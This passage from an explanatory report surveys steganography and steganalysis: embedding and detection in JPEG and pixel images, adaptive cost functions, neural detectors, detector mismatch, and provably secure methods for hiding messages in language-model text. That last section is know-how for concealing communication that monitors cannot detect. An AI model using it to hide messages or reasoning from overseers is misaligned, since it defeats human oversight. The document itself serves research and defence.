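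Willie would need to know what the histogram looked like before to notice that it had shrunk. Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea found how to estimate this from the suspect file. They decompressed the image, removed four columns of pixels and compressed it again with the same step sizes. The new blocks straddle the old ones, which removes most of the effects of embedding but hardly changes the picture. The copy's histogram is therefore close to that of the original cover.

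Suppose for one type of coefficient, the copy has 600 zeros and 200 values of 1 or −1, while the suspect image has 620 zeros. About 20 of the 200 must have become zeros, so F5 changed about 10% of the coefficients it could use. The real attack fits several such counts at once. It can fail if the cover was already JPEG-compressed with different step sizes, so Willie has to check for traces of that first.

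OutGuess and F5 each protected the statistic their designers had in mind but disturbed others. OutGuess preserved the histogram, which shows how often each value occurs but not which values are next to each other. It did this by making extra changes, which increased the discontinuities between blocks. F5 avoided equalising the counts of paired values, but it moved every changed coefficient toward zero, which left too many zeros. Willie's best possible test depends on the divergence between the distributions of whole innocent files and whole stego files, and a repair that fixes one count can easily increase that divergence.

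Böhme and Westfeld's *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis* gives a third example, a method that skips certain groups of pixels to evade the chi-square attack. Their new detector found messages hidden this way more reliably than the chi-square attack finds the same messages hidden by ordinary scattered replacement.

### A tiny change that did help

Alice gains much more from LSB matching. When a pixel's last digit doesn't match the message bit, she adds or subtracts 1 at random. A pixel of 150 that has to become odd may turn into 149 or 151, whereas replacement would always make it 151. Bob reads the last digits as before, and Alice changes as many pixels by the same amount. But there are no longer any closed pairs, and equal neighbours are as likely to move in one direction as the other. This removes the asymmetry that the chi-square attack, RS analysis and sample pair analysis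 rely on.

Ker and colleagues compared likelihood ratio tests for the two methods in their 2013 position paper, *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*. The difference is easiest to see if Willie can predict each pixel from its surroundings and the real values vary around his predictions in a bell curve. Let x be a pixel's value, x̄ the same value with its last digit flipped, μ the prediction and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For small embedding rates, the best tests average the following quantities over all pixels:

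replacement: (x − x̄)(x − μ)

matching: (x − μ)² − σ²

Under replacement, a changed pixel that is now odd can only have gone up, and one that is now even can only have gone down, so Willie knows the direction of any change. The factor x − x̄ is +1 for odd values and −1 for even ones, so all the changes push the average in the same direction. Under matching, upward and downward changes cancel, and the only effect is a slight increase in the spread of the noise.

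In an image of one million pixels with σ = 5, a message that fills 10% of the pixels changes 5% of them. Replacement moves Willie's average from 0 to 0.05, which is ten times the typical chance shift of 0.005. Matching raises the variance of the noise by 0.05, from 25 to 25.05, which is only 1.4 times the typical chance shift of 0.035. Willie would therefore need 50 times as many pixels to detect matching as reliably as replacement.

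This calculation overstates Willie's chances, because it assumes that he knows the original noise level. To notice a rise from 25 to 25.05, he must know the variance to within 0.2%, and noise differs far more than that between cameras, exposures and parts of a picture. He doesn't need to know the noise level to detect replacement, because the average is close to zero in an innocent image whatever its noise. Replacement therefore stayed easy to detect, since the test relies on a symmetry that almost every photograph has, whereas to detect LSB matching Willie has to learn what images from a particular source normally look like. Researchers eventually built fairly good detectors of matching, but by then Alice could also choose adaptive embedding, which puts the changes where the image is hardest to predict.

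### A later win at the highest JPEG qualities

Compression also creates regularities, some strict enough to give Willie another lasting advantage. In 2001, Fridrich, Goljan and Du showed that it is a mistake to hide data in the pixels of a decompressed JPEG image. Only some 8-by-8 pixel blocks can come out of a JPEG file with given step sizes, and even a small change may produce a block that can't.

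*Reverse JPEG Compatibility Attack* (Butora and Fridrich, 2019) applied similar reasoning to messages hidden in the JPEG coefficients themselves. At JPEG's highest quality setting, 100, every step size is 1, so rounding shifts each coefficient by at most half a unit. The original pixels are whole numbers. When Willie decompresses the file without rounding the pixel values, he gets those whole numbers plus a small error with a variance of 1/12. The values cluster around whole numbers, and are more than twice as common there as halfway between.

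Each hidden change moves a coefficient by a full unit, which adds to the error in the pixels. If embedding changes 10% of the coefficients, the variance rises from 0.083 to 0.183, and the clusters almost disappear. This happens whichever hiding method Alice uses, as long as her changes are independent of the rounding errors. The attack fails at lower qualities because larger steps cause larger rounding errors. At quality 98, the values in innocent images are already spread almost evenly.

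Butora and Fridrich trained a neural network to detect J-UNIWARD, an adaptive hiding method, from these rounding errors, and compared it with the same network trained on ordinary decompressed images. The payload is in bits per nonzero coefficient, excluding the first coefficient of each block. The figures are the share of correct decisions.

| Payload | Quality 100, rounding errors | Quality 100, ordinary | Quality 99, rounding errors | Quality 99, ordinary |
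|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.98% | 88.3% | 99.8% | 85.9% |
| 0.2 | 99.98% | 75.5% | 98.3% | 72.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 64.9% | 93.2% | 60.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 56.8% | 79.9% | 54.4% |

At quality 98, the network trained on rounding errors was right at most 57% of the time. On a more varied collection with four hiding methods, a retrained version wrongly flagged 0.15% of innocent images at quality 100 and caught at least 95% of the stego images from each method. At quality 99, it wrongly flagged 0.4% of innocent images and caught only 29% of the images from nsF5, an improved form of F5, which hid the shortest messages in the collection.

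Butora and Fridrich looked for ways to evade the attack. It depends on the original pixels being whole numbers, so Alice could write her own JPEG software that doesn't round them before compression. This cut the network's accuracy to 55%. But the two researchers knew of no JPEG program that works this way, so the files themselves would be suspicious. A second network could tell them from normal files every time, with or without a message.

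Alice does better if she still has the uncompressed original, because she then knows each rounding error and can choose changes that partly cancel it. At quality 100, this reduced the best detector's accuracy to 68% at a payload of 0.05, though accuracy was still above 99% at 0.4. Butora and Bas (2022), in *Fighting the Reverse JPEG Compatibility Attack*, designed a method that doesn't need the original. In their method, Alice chooses whether to raise or lower each coefficient so that the variance of the rounding errors changes as little as possible. At a payload of 0.05, the best version reduced a newer detector's accuracy from 99.8% to 84%, which is still too high for Alice to be safe.

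Unfamiliar software was a bigger threat to the attack than Alice's countermeasures. Butora, Bas and Cogranne (2023) found in *Analysis and Mitigation of the False Alarms of the Reverse JPEG Compatibility Attack* that a detector trained on images from one JPEG program raised many more false alarms on images from others. For example, Mozjpeg adjusts some coefficients to save space, and these adjustments look like a short message to the detector. The researchers retrained the detector on about 146,000 Flickr photographs made with many unknown programs. It then caught about 90% of stego images while wrongly flagging one innocent image in 10,000, though they tested it only with a large payload of 0.4.

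The retrained detector still can't handle images from devices that drop the fractional part of each coefficient instead of rounding to the nearest whole number. Most coefficients in such an image are zeros with larger errors than usual, so an innocent file looks like a stego file. *Steganography and its Detection in JPEG Images Obtained with the "TRUNC" Quantizer* (2020) warns that an analyst unaware of this practice will get 100% false alarms. Butora and colleagues recommend other detection methods for these images.

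Within its range, the attack comes close to a durable win. Its opponents know exactly how it works, and four years after its publication it reached a usable false-alarm rate on web photographs. But the range is narrow. About 14% of the JPEG images on Flickr that use standard step sizes have quality 100, and another 4% have quality 99. Butora and Fridrich, in *Extending the Reverse JPEG Compatibility Attack to Double Compressed Images*, widened it to files compressed twice, first at quality 93 or higher and then at the same quality or higher. If Alice knows about the attack, she can avoid both versions by using a file compressed once, at quality 90.

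### Why people kept using broken methods

Many users of hiding programs never followed this research. In 2019, Butora and Fridrich listed Jsteg, OutGuess and F5 among the programs that were still freely available. Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich improved the 2001 attack on decompressed JPEG images in *Advancing the JPEG Compatibility Attack* (2023), and they could still test it on the output of real tools from the Internet.

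Malware writers also kept using LSB replacement. In 2022, the security company Avast reported that the hacking group Worok had hidden malicious code in the last bits of the pixel values in PNG images. Such attackers need to get a file past virus scanners and network filters, which rarely test pictures for hidden data, so a weak hiding method works as well for them as a strong one. Such tests had existed for two decades by then. In 2001, Provos and Honeyman had run some on two million images from the auction site eBay, and Fridrich and colleagues had recommended that all virus-detection software check images for hidden information.

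## How did later hiding methods escape detection?

With LSB matching, Willie had to look for a slight rise in noise instead of a broken symmetry. From 2010 onward, designers made that rise harder to detect by concentrating the changes in gravel, foliage and other rough areas, where Willie can't predict the original pixel values.

### Giving each pixel a cost

In adaptive embedding, Alice first gives every pixel a cost, which is low in gravel and high in clear sky. She then looks for the set of changes that carries her message at the lowest total cost. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, give the best possible solution when she can raise or lower a pixel by 1. A pixel with cost c should change with probability

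p = 2e^(−λc) / (1 + 2e^(−λc))

where Alice sets λ so that the message just fits. If λ is 1, a pixel with a cost of 1 changes 42% of the time and a pixel with a cost of 5 about 1.3% of the time.

Bob doesn't have the original image, so he can't tell which pixels Alice changed. He can still read the message if they agree on a suitable code. Suppose Alice wants to hide two bits in three pixels with the values 150, 153 and 151, whose last binary digits are 0, 1 and 1. Bob will add the digits in pairs and keep only whether each sum is even (0) or odd (1):

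first bit = first digit + third digit

second bit = second digit + third digit

The three pixels currently carry the message 1, 0. Alice can turn it into 0, 0 by changing the first pixel, into 1, 1 by changing the second, and into 0, 1 by changing the third. She never needs more than one change, and for a random message she makes three quarters of a change on average, compared with one if she overwrote two last digits directly.

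F5 used this code to make fewer changes, while adaptive methods use such codes to lower the total cost of the changes. Suppose the third pixel is in the sky and costs 10 to change, while the other two are in gravel and cost 1 each. Alice can send 0, 1 by changing the first two pixels instead of the third, for a total cost of 2, and Bob reads the message in the same way.

Syndrome-trellis codes, which Filler, Judas and Fridrich published in 2011, extend the idea to whole images. Each message bit depends on a short run of pixels, and neighbouring runs overlap. A program goes through the image pixel by pixel, tracking the message bits that later pixels can still affect. For each combination of values those bits could have, it stores only the set of changes with the least total distortion. With ten such bits, it stores 1,024 candidates at a time, however large the image is. These codes come close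 to the lowest possible distortion, so designers could concentrate on choosing how much distortion to assign to each pixel change.

### HUGO and the BOSS contest

HUGO, which appeared in 2010, penalized changes that would shift the statistics detectors used. Steganalysts describe an image by a list of these statistics, called features, and train a classifier to tell the lists of innocent images from those of stego images. *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*, the paper that introduced HUGO, describes a list that can exceed ten million features. Alice can handle such a long list because she only has to keep each feature close to its value in the original image, while Willie would have to learn what is normal for all of them.

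HUGO's designers then invited other researchers to break it in a contest called BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System), which ran from September 2010 to January 2011. They released the program and about 9,000 photographs so that contestants could make their own stego images for training. The test set had 1,000 greyscale images, each 512 by 512 pixels. About half of them carried a message of 0.4 bits per pixel, or about 105,000 bits per image. The winning team, from Binghamton University, classified 80.3% of the images correctly.

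The best team misclassified one image in five, although the message was 80 times as long as the limit Fridrich and colleagues had set for safe LSB replacement. But HUGO was clearly detectable at this payload, even though it protected millions of features.

The winners describe their attack in *Steganalysis of Content-Adaptive Steganography in Spatial Domain* (2011). HUGO protected the differences between adjacent pixels, so they measured how far each pixel departed from predictions based on several neighbours. OutGuess had failed in much the same way, by preserving one kind of statistic while disturbing others. Detectors would now need tens of thousands of features, and designers had reason to stop tailoring their methods to one set of features. Later in 2011, members of the winning team published *On Dangers of Overtraining Steganography to an Incomplete Cover Model*.

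### Better costs after HUGO

An edge is a tempting place to hide data because brightness changes sharply across it. But brightness may hardly change along the edge, so Willie can predict a pixel from its neighbours in that direction. WOW (2012) therefore measures roughness with three directional filters and adds the reciprocals:

cost = 1/a + 1/b + 1/c

In gravel, the three values might be 10, 10 and 10, for a cost of 0.3. On the edge of a roof, they might be 30, 30 and 0.5, for a cost of about 2.1. The edge is rougher on average, but its cost is about seven times as high because it is smooth in one direction.

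S-UNIWARD, from the same laboratory, measures each change to a filtered value relative to the original value. A change of one unit counts heavily if the original was near zero and very little if it was 50. The same measure works for JPEG files, where the method is called J-UNIWARD.

HILL (2014) uses a simpler measure of roughness, then averages the penalties for changing each pixel over squares of 15 by 15 pixels. This lowers the penalty for a predictable-looking pixel in the middle of gravel and raises it for a lone rough pixel in the sky, so the changes are concentrated inside large textured areas.

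MiPOD (2016) replaced these rules of thumb with a statistical model. It treats each pixel as a predictable value plus bell-shaped noise, estimates the standard deviation σ of that noise, and chooses the changes that make Willie's best test as weak as possible. Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2023), in *Limits of Data Driven Steganography Detectors*, give the strength d of that test as

d² = 2 Σ β² / σ⁴

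where the sum covers all pixels, and β is the probability that Alice raises a pixel by 1, which equals the probability that she lowers it. When d is 0, Willie can only guess. When it is 2, his detection error is 16%, and when it is 4, his error is about 2%. Since σ appears to the fourth power, a change in a place with four times as much noise adds only 1/256 as much to d².

The gain can be very large. For example, Alice might hide a message of about 37,000 bits in a 256 by 256 pixel image where σ is 2 in one half and 8 in the other. If she spreads the message evenly, she changes 10% of the pixels, d is 3.2 and Willie's detection error is about 5%. If she uses only the noisy half, she has to change 28% of the pixels there, or 14% of the whole image, but d falls to 0.56 and Willie's error rises to 39%, even though he knows the noise level at every pixel.

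Whether one cost function is better than another is less certain, because designers usually tested them on BOSSbase, the contest's photographs. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) compared WOW, S-UNIWARD, HILL and MiPOD on two other versions of these images and found that the methods' ranking depended on the version. It warns that a method tuned to one collection may do much worse on another.

### Rich models and neural networks

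Steganalysts turned the approach that won BOSS into a general tool called a rich model. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours in dozens of different ways and rounds the prediction errors to a few levels, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. It then counts how often each sequence of four neighbouring errors occurs. The best-known version, which Fridrich and Kodovský published in 2012, has 34,671 features. That is too many for an ordinary classifier, so steganalysts train many simple ones on random selections of features and combine their votes. They could now retrain the same tool on the output of each new hiding method instead of studying the method by hand.

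Neural networks learned the features too. According to Chaumont (2020), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, the first network to come close to rich models appeared in 2015. Most early networks began with fixed filters that remove the picture's content and leave the noise, and one took 30 such filters from a rich model. *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019) introduced SRNet, which learns its own filters. Chaumont estimates that this requires over 15,000 training pairs of cover and stego images, compared with about 4,000 for networks with fixed filters.

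These networks differ from those that recognise objects in photographs, which usually average and shrink the image early on, removing noise. For a steganalyst, as Barni and colleagues explain, the signal is in the noise and the picture interferes with it, so early averaging would erase the evidence. Networks also have an advantage over rich models, which add up counts across the whole image. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues note that a network can detect changes locally and, in extreme cases, classify an image based on a single influential change.

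Willie can also work out where Alice probably hid the message, because her small changes hardly affect the costs he computes from the picture. SRNet's detection improved further when it received a map of these probable places as a second input.

Barni and colleagues plotted the error of detectors from 2011 to 2018 when tested against HILL at 0.4 bits per pixel. They credit rich models with the improvements up to 2016 and neural networks with those in 2017 and 2018. HILL's rules have stayed the same since it came out in 2014, so the curve shows how a fixed generator fares as detectors improve.

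### Who leads at which payload

Wu and Wang's recent tests of SRNet cover shorter messages too. They used BOSSbase photographs reduced to 256 by 256 pixels and trained the network on each method it had to detect. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write new cost functions and kept the hardest to detect. The figures are detection errors.

| Method | 0.1 bits per pixel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
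|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOW | 26.4% | 18.0% | 13.6% | 10.5% |
| S-UNIWARD | 32.5% | 21.7% | 15.7% | 11.4% |
| HILL | 34.5% | 26.0% | 20.6% | 15.7% |
| HILL, revised by GPT-4o | 35.6% | 27.0% | 22.4% | 16.5% |

The result for S-UNIWARD at 0.4 agrees with other tests. The code page *Pytorch implementation of SRNet* lists 89.4% accuracy for an unofficial version of the network and 89.8% for the original, so both have error rates just over 10%.

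GPT-4o's revision of HILL replaced the 15 by 15 average with a smoother filter, which raised the detector's error by one or two percentage points. Reducing the message from 0.4 to 0.1 bits per pixel raised the error by 19 points. The sender therefore gains much more from sending a shorter message than from using a better cost function.

At 0.4 bits per pixel, Willie has a clear advantage, but it is too small for screening large numbers of images. If the scores of innocent and stego images follow bell curves of equal width, an error of 15.7% means he catches about 38% of HILL's images at a 1% false-alarm rate. At 0.1 bits per pixel, he catches about 6%. Real scores don't follow these curves exactly, but the calculation shows that a detector offers little protection against short messages.

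Even at 0.1 bits per pixel, one of these small images can hold about 800 characters of plain text. Under the square root law, though, the same rate would be easier to detect in a larger image.

Alice's advantage also depends on how little Willie knows about each picture. To measure this, Kaziakhmedov and colleagues replaced the noise in photographs with artificial noise whose statistics they knew, which let them calculate the best possible test. They made 25 such image collections for HILL and 25 for MiPOD, with messages of 0.4 bits per pixel. The best test was nearly perfect on all of them, while SRNet fell well short, especially on textured images. Training a network on many versions of a single textured scene made up most of the difference.

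In an earlier study of this kind, *Are we there yet?*, Boroumand, Fridrich and Cogranne (2019) had concluded that detectors were "much closer now" to the limit, with room for improvement. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues found that earlier work had compared the two kinds of detector incorrectly, which made trained detectors look better than they were. The best test can't be used on real photographs because it needs the exact noise level and expected value of every pixel.

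New technology doesn't help Alice if she hides too much. Some neural networks hide an entire picture inside another of the same size, a far larger payload than HILL's. Kumar, Singhal and colleagues (*StegGNN*, 2026) tested such a method against StegExpose, an older detection tool, which had an AUC of only 0.56. But SRNet exceeded 95% accuracy when they retrained it on about 100 pairs of images from the method's output. Mallet and Bas (2026) detected this kind of hiding with over 99% accuracy using a rich model.

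### When Alice knows the distribution

All these methods start from a photograph, and nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs. Text from a language model avoids this problem. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. If Alice would normally send text generated this way, she knows the exact distribution of her innocent messages, which perfect security requires.

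Suppose the model has written "On Sunday we went to the" and gives "beach" a probability of 40%, "park" 35% and "museum" 25%. A program can sample from these by drawing a random number r between 0 and 1. It writes "beach" if r is below 0.40, "park" if r is between 0.40 and 0.75, and "museum" otherwise.

*Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) explains how Discop (2023) hides a bit in this draw. Alice and Bob both generate r from their secret key. To send a 0, Alice uses r itself. To send a 1, she adds one half to r, and subtracts 1 if the result exceeds 1. If r is 0.10, a 0 produces "beach", and a 1 moves the number to 0.60 and produces "park". Bob knows r, so he can work out the bit from the word. Willie doesn't know r, and the shifted number is just as random as the original, so every word appears exactly as often as it would without a message.

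Sometimes both numbers point to the same word, and Alice can't send a bit. This happens often when the model strongly favours one word, so Discop wastes some of the available capacity. Other methods use more of it by choosing the best coupling, a table that links message bits to words while keeping the total for each word unchanged:

| | beach | park | museum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 0% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
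| Bit is 1 | 40% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Total | 40% | 35% | 25% | 100% |

To send a 0, Alice writes "park" 70% of the time and "museum" 30%. To send a 1, she writes "beach" 80% of the time and "museum" 20%. Encryption makes the bits look like fair coin tosses, so the words Willie sees follow the model's own probabilities, shown in the bottom row. Bob is certain of the bit if he sees "beach" or "park". If he sees "museum", he knows only that there is a 60% chance the bit is 0.

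*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states two theorems about such tables. The first is that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it follows from a coupling. The second is that, among those methods, the one that conveys the most information uses the coupling with the lowest entropy, which packs the probability into as few cells as possible. A table that split every word equally between 0 and 1 would also be perfectly secure, but Bob would learn nothing from it.

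iMEC (2023) applies this step repeatedly. After each word, Alice and Bob update the probabilities of the possible messages and build a new coupling for the next word. In the example, the rows would now total 60% and 40%. They continue until one message is almost certain, which leaves a small risk of error. Each step is also slow, because a real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and finding the best coupling exactly is computationally infeasible in general. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) introduced a faster method that also leaves the model's distribution unchanged. With GPT-2, it hid up to 1,555 bits per second, or almost 200 characters of plain text each second.

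*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) reports that in experiments the new method used nearly all the randomness in the model's choices. The survey traces this line of work back to arithmetic coding, which in 2019 closely but not exactly matched the model's distribution.

### A test on generated images

Generated images can carry messages in a similar way, but a test of one method shows that a nearly correct distribution isn't enough. Stable Diffusion turns a list of 16,384 random numbers into a picture. Hu and colleagues replaced these numbers with a message, written as +1s and −1s and scrambled with a secret key so that each number looked like the random one it replaced. The recipient can run the generator backwards to recover the numbers approximately, then unscramble them. Detectors that examined the finished pictures found nothing.

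Levecque, Noirault and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix*, also ran the generator backwards, and looked at all the numbers together. The square root of the sum of their squares varies slightly from one innocent picture to the next. In Hu's method it is always exactly 128, because every +1 or −1 adds 1 to the sum and scrambling doesn't change the total. Running the generator backwards adds errors that hide most of this difference, so the detection error was 48% for a single picture, but it fell to 45% for ten pictures and 34% for a hundred. Willie didn't need the secret key or the text prompt for each picture.

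The team repaired the method by multiplying the whole list by a random factor, chosen so that the total varies as it does in pictures without a hidden message. Bob only looks at whether each number is positive or negative, so he can still read the message. The detection error returned to about 50%, even for large batches. OutGuess's designer had to protect statistics of photographs without knowing their full distribution, but here Alice knows the target distribution and can correct any difference anyone finds. Testing one quantity can't rule out other differences, whereas the proofs for Discop and iMEC cover every possible test.

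### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that Willie can't guess the key. In practice, Alice and Bob expand a short key into all the random numbers they need, so the guarantee holds only against wardens with realistic computing power.

Bob must also reproduce the model's probabilities, which requires the same model, the same preceding text and nearly identical arithmetic. Two computers can give slightly different results even when they run the same model. *STEALTH* (2026) points out that in some methods, a small difference at one token can shift the choices at every later token and garble the rest of the message. Its method limits the damage to the token where the difference occurs.

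The text also has to arrive unchanged, so a warden who rewords every message can destroy the hidden one without detecting it. Some methods don't require Bob to have the exact probabilities, but *STEALTH* notes that they carry much less data.

Better language models can also leave less room for a message. If a model gives one word a probability of 99% and a single alternative 1%, the choice between them can carry at most about 0.08 bits on average, compared with 1.56 bits in the Sunday example. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, describe this as a severe limit for large language models. Their method is still limited by the model's randomness, but it uses more of what is available by letting Bob keep a list of possible messages, then using extra bits at the end to identify the right one.

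The assumption that Alice has an innocent reason to send AI output depends more on her circumstances than the other assumptions do. Perfect security here means that her text looks exactly like ordinary text from the same model. It may still differ from what a person would write, and *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) cautions that the predictions of generative models remain unreliable. If Alice claims to have written her letters herself, Willie only has to recognise that a machine wrote them.

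## Why do laboratory detectors of hidden messages fail in the field?

In 2013, eight leading researchers judged that good methods of hiding a message in a single image were ready for real use but that steganalysis was not. Their position paper, *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, listed more than twenty open problems, including how to detect messages hidden by an unknown method and how to examine many files together.

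A laboratory detector gets information that an investigator in the field lacks. Wu and Wang, for example, trained SRNet on the same photograph collection and hiding methods that they tested it on. In a typical test, half the images carry a message. An investigator who monitors a social network doesn't know which cameras and programs produced the pictures or how the sender hides messages, and has to find the sender's few files among millions of innocent ones. *Universal Batch Steganalysis* (Pevny, 2014), a report on joint research with Andrew Ker, describes the laboratory assumptions as "potentially unrealistic knowledge".

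### Images from an unfamiliar source

Mismatch is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. In steganalysis, it comes more from the noise in the pictures than from their subjects. A camera sensor adds random noise to every pixel, and software then smooths, sharpens, shrinks and compresses the picture. These steps hardly change what a viewer sees, but they change the noise, which a detector analyzes to find the message.

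Suppose a detector has learned that pictures have a noise variance of 25 without a hidden message and 26 with one, so it flags everything above 25.5. On a phone that smooths its pictures more, the variances might be 15 and 16, and the detector would miss every message. After a program sharpens the pictures, the variances might be 40 and 41, and the detector would flag every picture, including those without a message.

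Abecidan, Itier and colleagues measured this effect in *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (2022), using 1,115 photographs from one Canon camera model. They processed the raw files, which hold the sensor's unprocessed readings, in 243 different ways. They then hid large messages in the images with UERD, an adaptive method for JPEG files, and trained a simple classifier on the images from each process. Two of the processes differed only in how strongly they removed noise. The figures are detection errors.

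| Training images | Tested without denoising | Tested with maximum denoising |
|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 5% | 77% |
| Maximum denoising | 48% | 0.18% |

An error of 77% is worse than guessing. It means the detector flagged more than half of the innocent images and missed more than half of the stego images.

Two contests called ALASKA, the second in 2020, were meant to make research more realistic by using more varied images. The ALASKA photographs come from 479 cameras, with light-sensitivity settings from ISO 16 to ISO 51,200. Higher settings produce more noise.

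Abecidan and colleagues trained a strong neural network on ALASKA images, on two older collections (BOSSbase and BOWS-2) and on photographs from the website Flickr. The hiding method was J-UNIWARD, with half a bit per nonzero coefficient. Adding their reported losses to the error of a matched detector gives these detection errors:

| Training images | Tested on BOSSbase and BOWS-2 | Tested on ALASKA | Tested on Flickr |
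|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSbase and BOWS-2 | 13% | 32% | 40% |
| ALASKA | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Flickr | 26% | 35% | 24% |

Even without mismatch, the error was twice as high on ALASKA images as on the older collections. A network trained on ALASKA's varied images still had an error rate close to guessing on Flickr images. The team had chosen Flickr pictures from Canon cameras similar to the one in their first experiment, so unknown editing software is a more likely cause of the high error than unfamiliar sensors.

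### Attempts to repair the mismatch

One remedy is to train on a mixture of sources that resembles as many others as possible. Abecidan and colleagues searched their 243 processes for small sets that could represent the rest, and found a set of five. For each of the 243, a detector trained on the best match among the five lost at most 10 percentage points. Denoising, shrinking, and sharpening after shrinking contributed most to making a source hard to represent.

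The best mixture for Flickr reduced the loss to 10 points, compared with 16 to 20 for standard training sets, and used only 11,000 training images instead of 64,000. Mixtures of the same number of randomly chosen processes lost 17 points on average. But the error on Flickr was still 34%, and the mixture did worse than ALASKA on BOSSbase and BOWS-2.

An investigator with a batch of pictures that were all processed the same way can instead look for the training source most like the batch. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis*, described each source by the main directions in which its image features vary, then chose the source whose directions best matched those of the batch. Hidden messages barely change these directions, so the investigator doesn't need to know how many of the pictures carry one. In a test with 1,000 artificial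 processes, this method lost more than 5 points of accuracy on at most 2% of them, compared with about 9% for a classifier that chose a source separately for each image. The new method's largest loss was 16 points.

In *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate the unknown processing itself. Their program TADA takes 500 raw photographs and learns a small filter that gives their noise the same statistics as the noise in the suspect pictures. The investigator then trains a detector on photographs processed with that filter. TADA did better than earlier remedies on artificial and real test sets, but its filter can't imitate resizing, and the investigator has to know the hiding method and the JPEG step sizes.

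A detector can also leave some images unclassified. Pevny and Ker proposed combining a model of innocent images with a model of stego images. The detector gives a verdict if an image fits only one model, and returns "don't know" if it fits both or neither. This prevents some confident mistakes on unfamiliar images, but someone still has to decide what to do with the unclassified ones.

### When the hiding method changes

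In all these experiments, Willie knew the hiding method. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, SADBench, that also tests detectors when he doesn't. It has eight detectors and twelve hiding methods, most of them neural networks. Seven methods hide a whole picture inside another, and five hide text. The hidden pictures were hateful memes, and the hidden texts were harmful instructions of the kind people use to attack AI models. The covers came from ALASKA and DIV2K, a collection of high-quality photographs.

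Sun and colleagues mainly report the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A perfect detector scores 1 and a detector that catches nothing scores 0. Half of the test images carried a message, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67.

When the training and test images matched, the two best detectors, StegNet and SiaStegNet, averaged at least 0.98 against hidden pictures and about 0.97 against hidden text. They detected even methods whose changes were almost invisible. Other detectors were less consistent, and SRNet did no better than chance against DeepMIH, the method that hid pictures best. Sun and colleagues trained SRNet on about 5,000 ALASKA covers, which may be too few, since Chaumont estimated that it needs over 15,000 training pairs.

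The scores often collapsed when either the cover images or the hiding method changed:

| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | F1 when matched | F1 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | DS in ALASKA images | DS in DIV2K images | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| SiaStegNet | CLPSTNet in DIV2K images | CLPSTNet in ALASKA images | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| StegNet | RoSteALS in ALASKA images | RoSteALS in DIV2K images | 1.00 | 0.98 |
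| StegNet | StegFormer | CRoSS | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN | FNNS | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| XuNet | CRoSS | HiNet | 1.00 | 0.88 |

With equal numbers of innocent and stego images, an F1 of 0.03 means the detector caught at most about 3% of the messages. The result for CRoSS is the most surprising, because CRoSS alters pictures so heavily that every neural detector trained on it scored at least 0.97. StegNet had learned the traces of StegFormer and missed the much larger but different changes that CRoSS makes. Detectors trained on images hiding pictures and tested on images hiding text, or the reverse, averaged between 0.10 and 0.30. Detectors of AI-generated images have a similar weakness.

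Some hiding methods worked much better than this with new cover images. After training on ALASKA images, CLPSTNet hid texts in DIV2K images and recovered 98% of the texts without error. When trained on DIV2K and tested on ALASKA, it recovered 86%. But mismatch can also affect hiding methods. When Sun and colleagues gave CLPSTNet a different set of harmful instructions to hide, the share it recovered perfectly fell from 98% to 38%.

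Willie can recover quickly if he obtains examples of the new method. The detectors took 0.2 to 0.5 hours to train, while most of the networks that hide pictures took 13 to 57 hours, and DeepMIH took 153. A trained detector needs only about 1.5 milliseconds per image. His speed advantage is smaller against methods such as HILL, which follow fixed rules and need no training. Sun and colleagues consider getting the right examples the main obstacle for defenders.

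SADBench probably overstates how well detectors do in matched conditions, because the people hiding messages did not adapt to the detectors and the hidden messages were whole pictures, which are very large payloads. The F1 scores may exaggerate the collapse after a change, because they depend on a fixed threshold, and a new threshold might recover some of the lost performance. Willie could also run several detectors, each trained on a different method. This would help against methods he has examples of, but the detectors' false alarms would add up.

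### Searching for something rare

False alarms were the main problem in the first large search for hidden messages on the Internet. Newspapers had reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites. *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) tested this claim with Stegdetect, a program that looks for traces of JSteg, JPHide and an early version of OutGuess. Stegdetect gave no false alarms on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera, but it flagged about 17,000 of two million images from eBay.

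If almost all of those alarms were false, the false-alarm rate on eBay was about 0.8%. At that rate, the chance of no false alarms on the 1,500 camera photographs would have been less than one in 100,000, so the difference was due to the images, not luck. Provos and Honeyman noticed that many eBay pictures were of much lower quality than their camera photographs, and that drawings and plain backgrounds could trigger the detector.

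To check whether the flagged images contained messages, the researchers used sixty computers to try passwords from a dictionary on the 15,000 images that Stegdetect had flagged for JPHide. This recovered the messages in test images they had planted with known passwords, but no genuine message.

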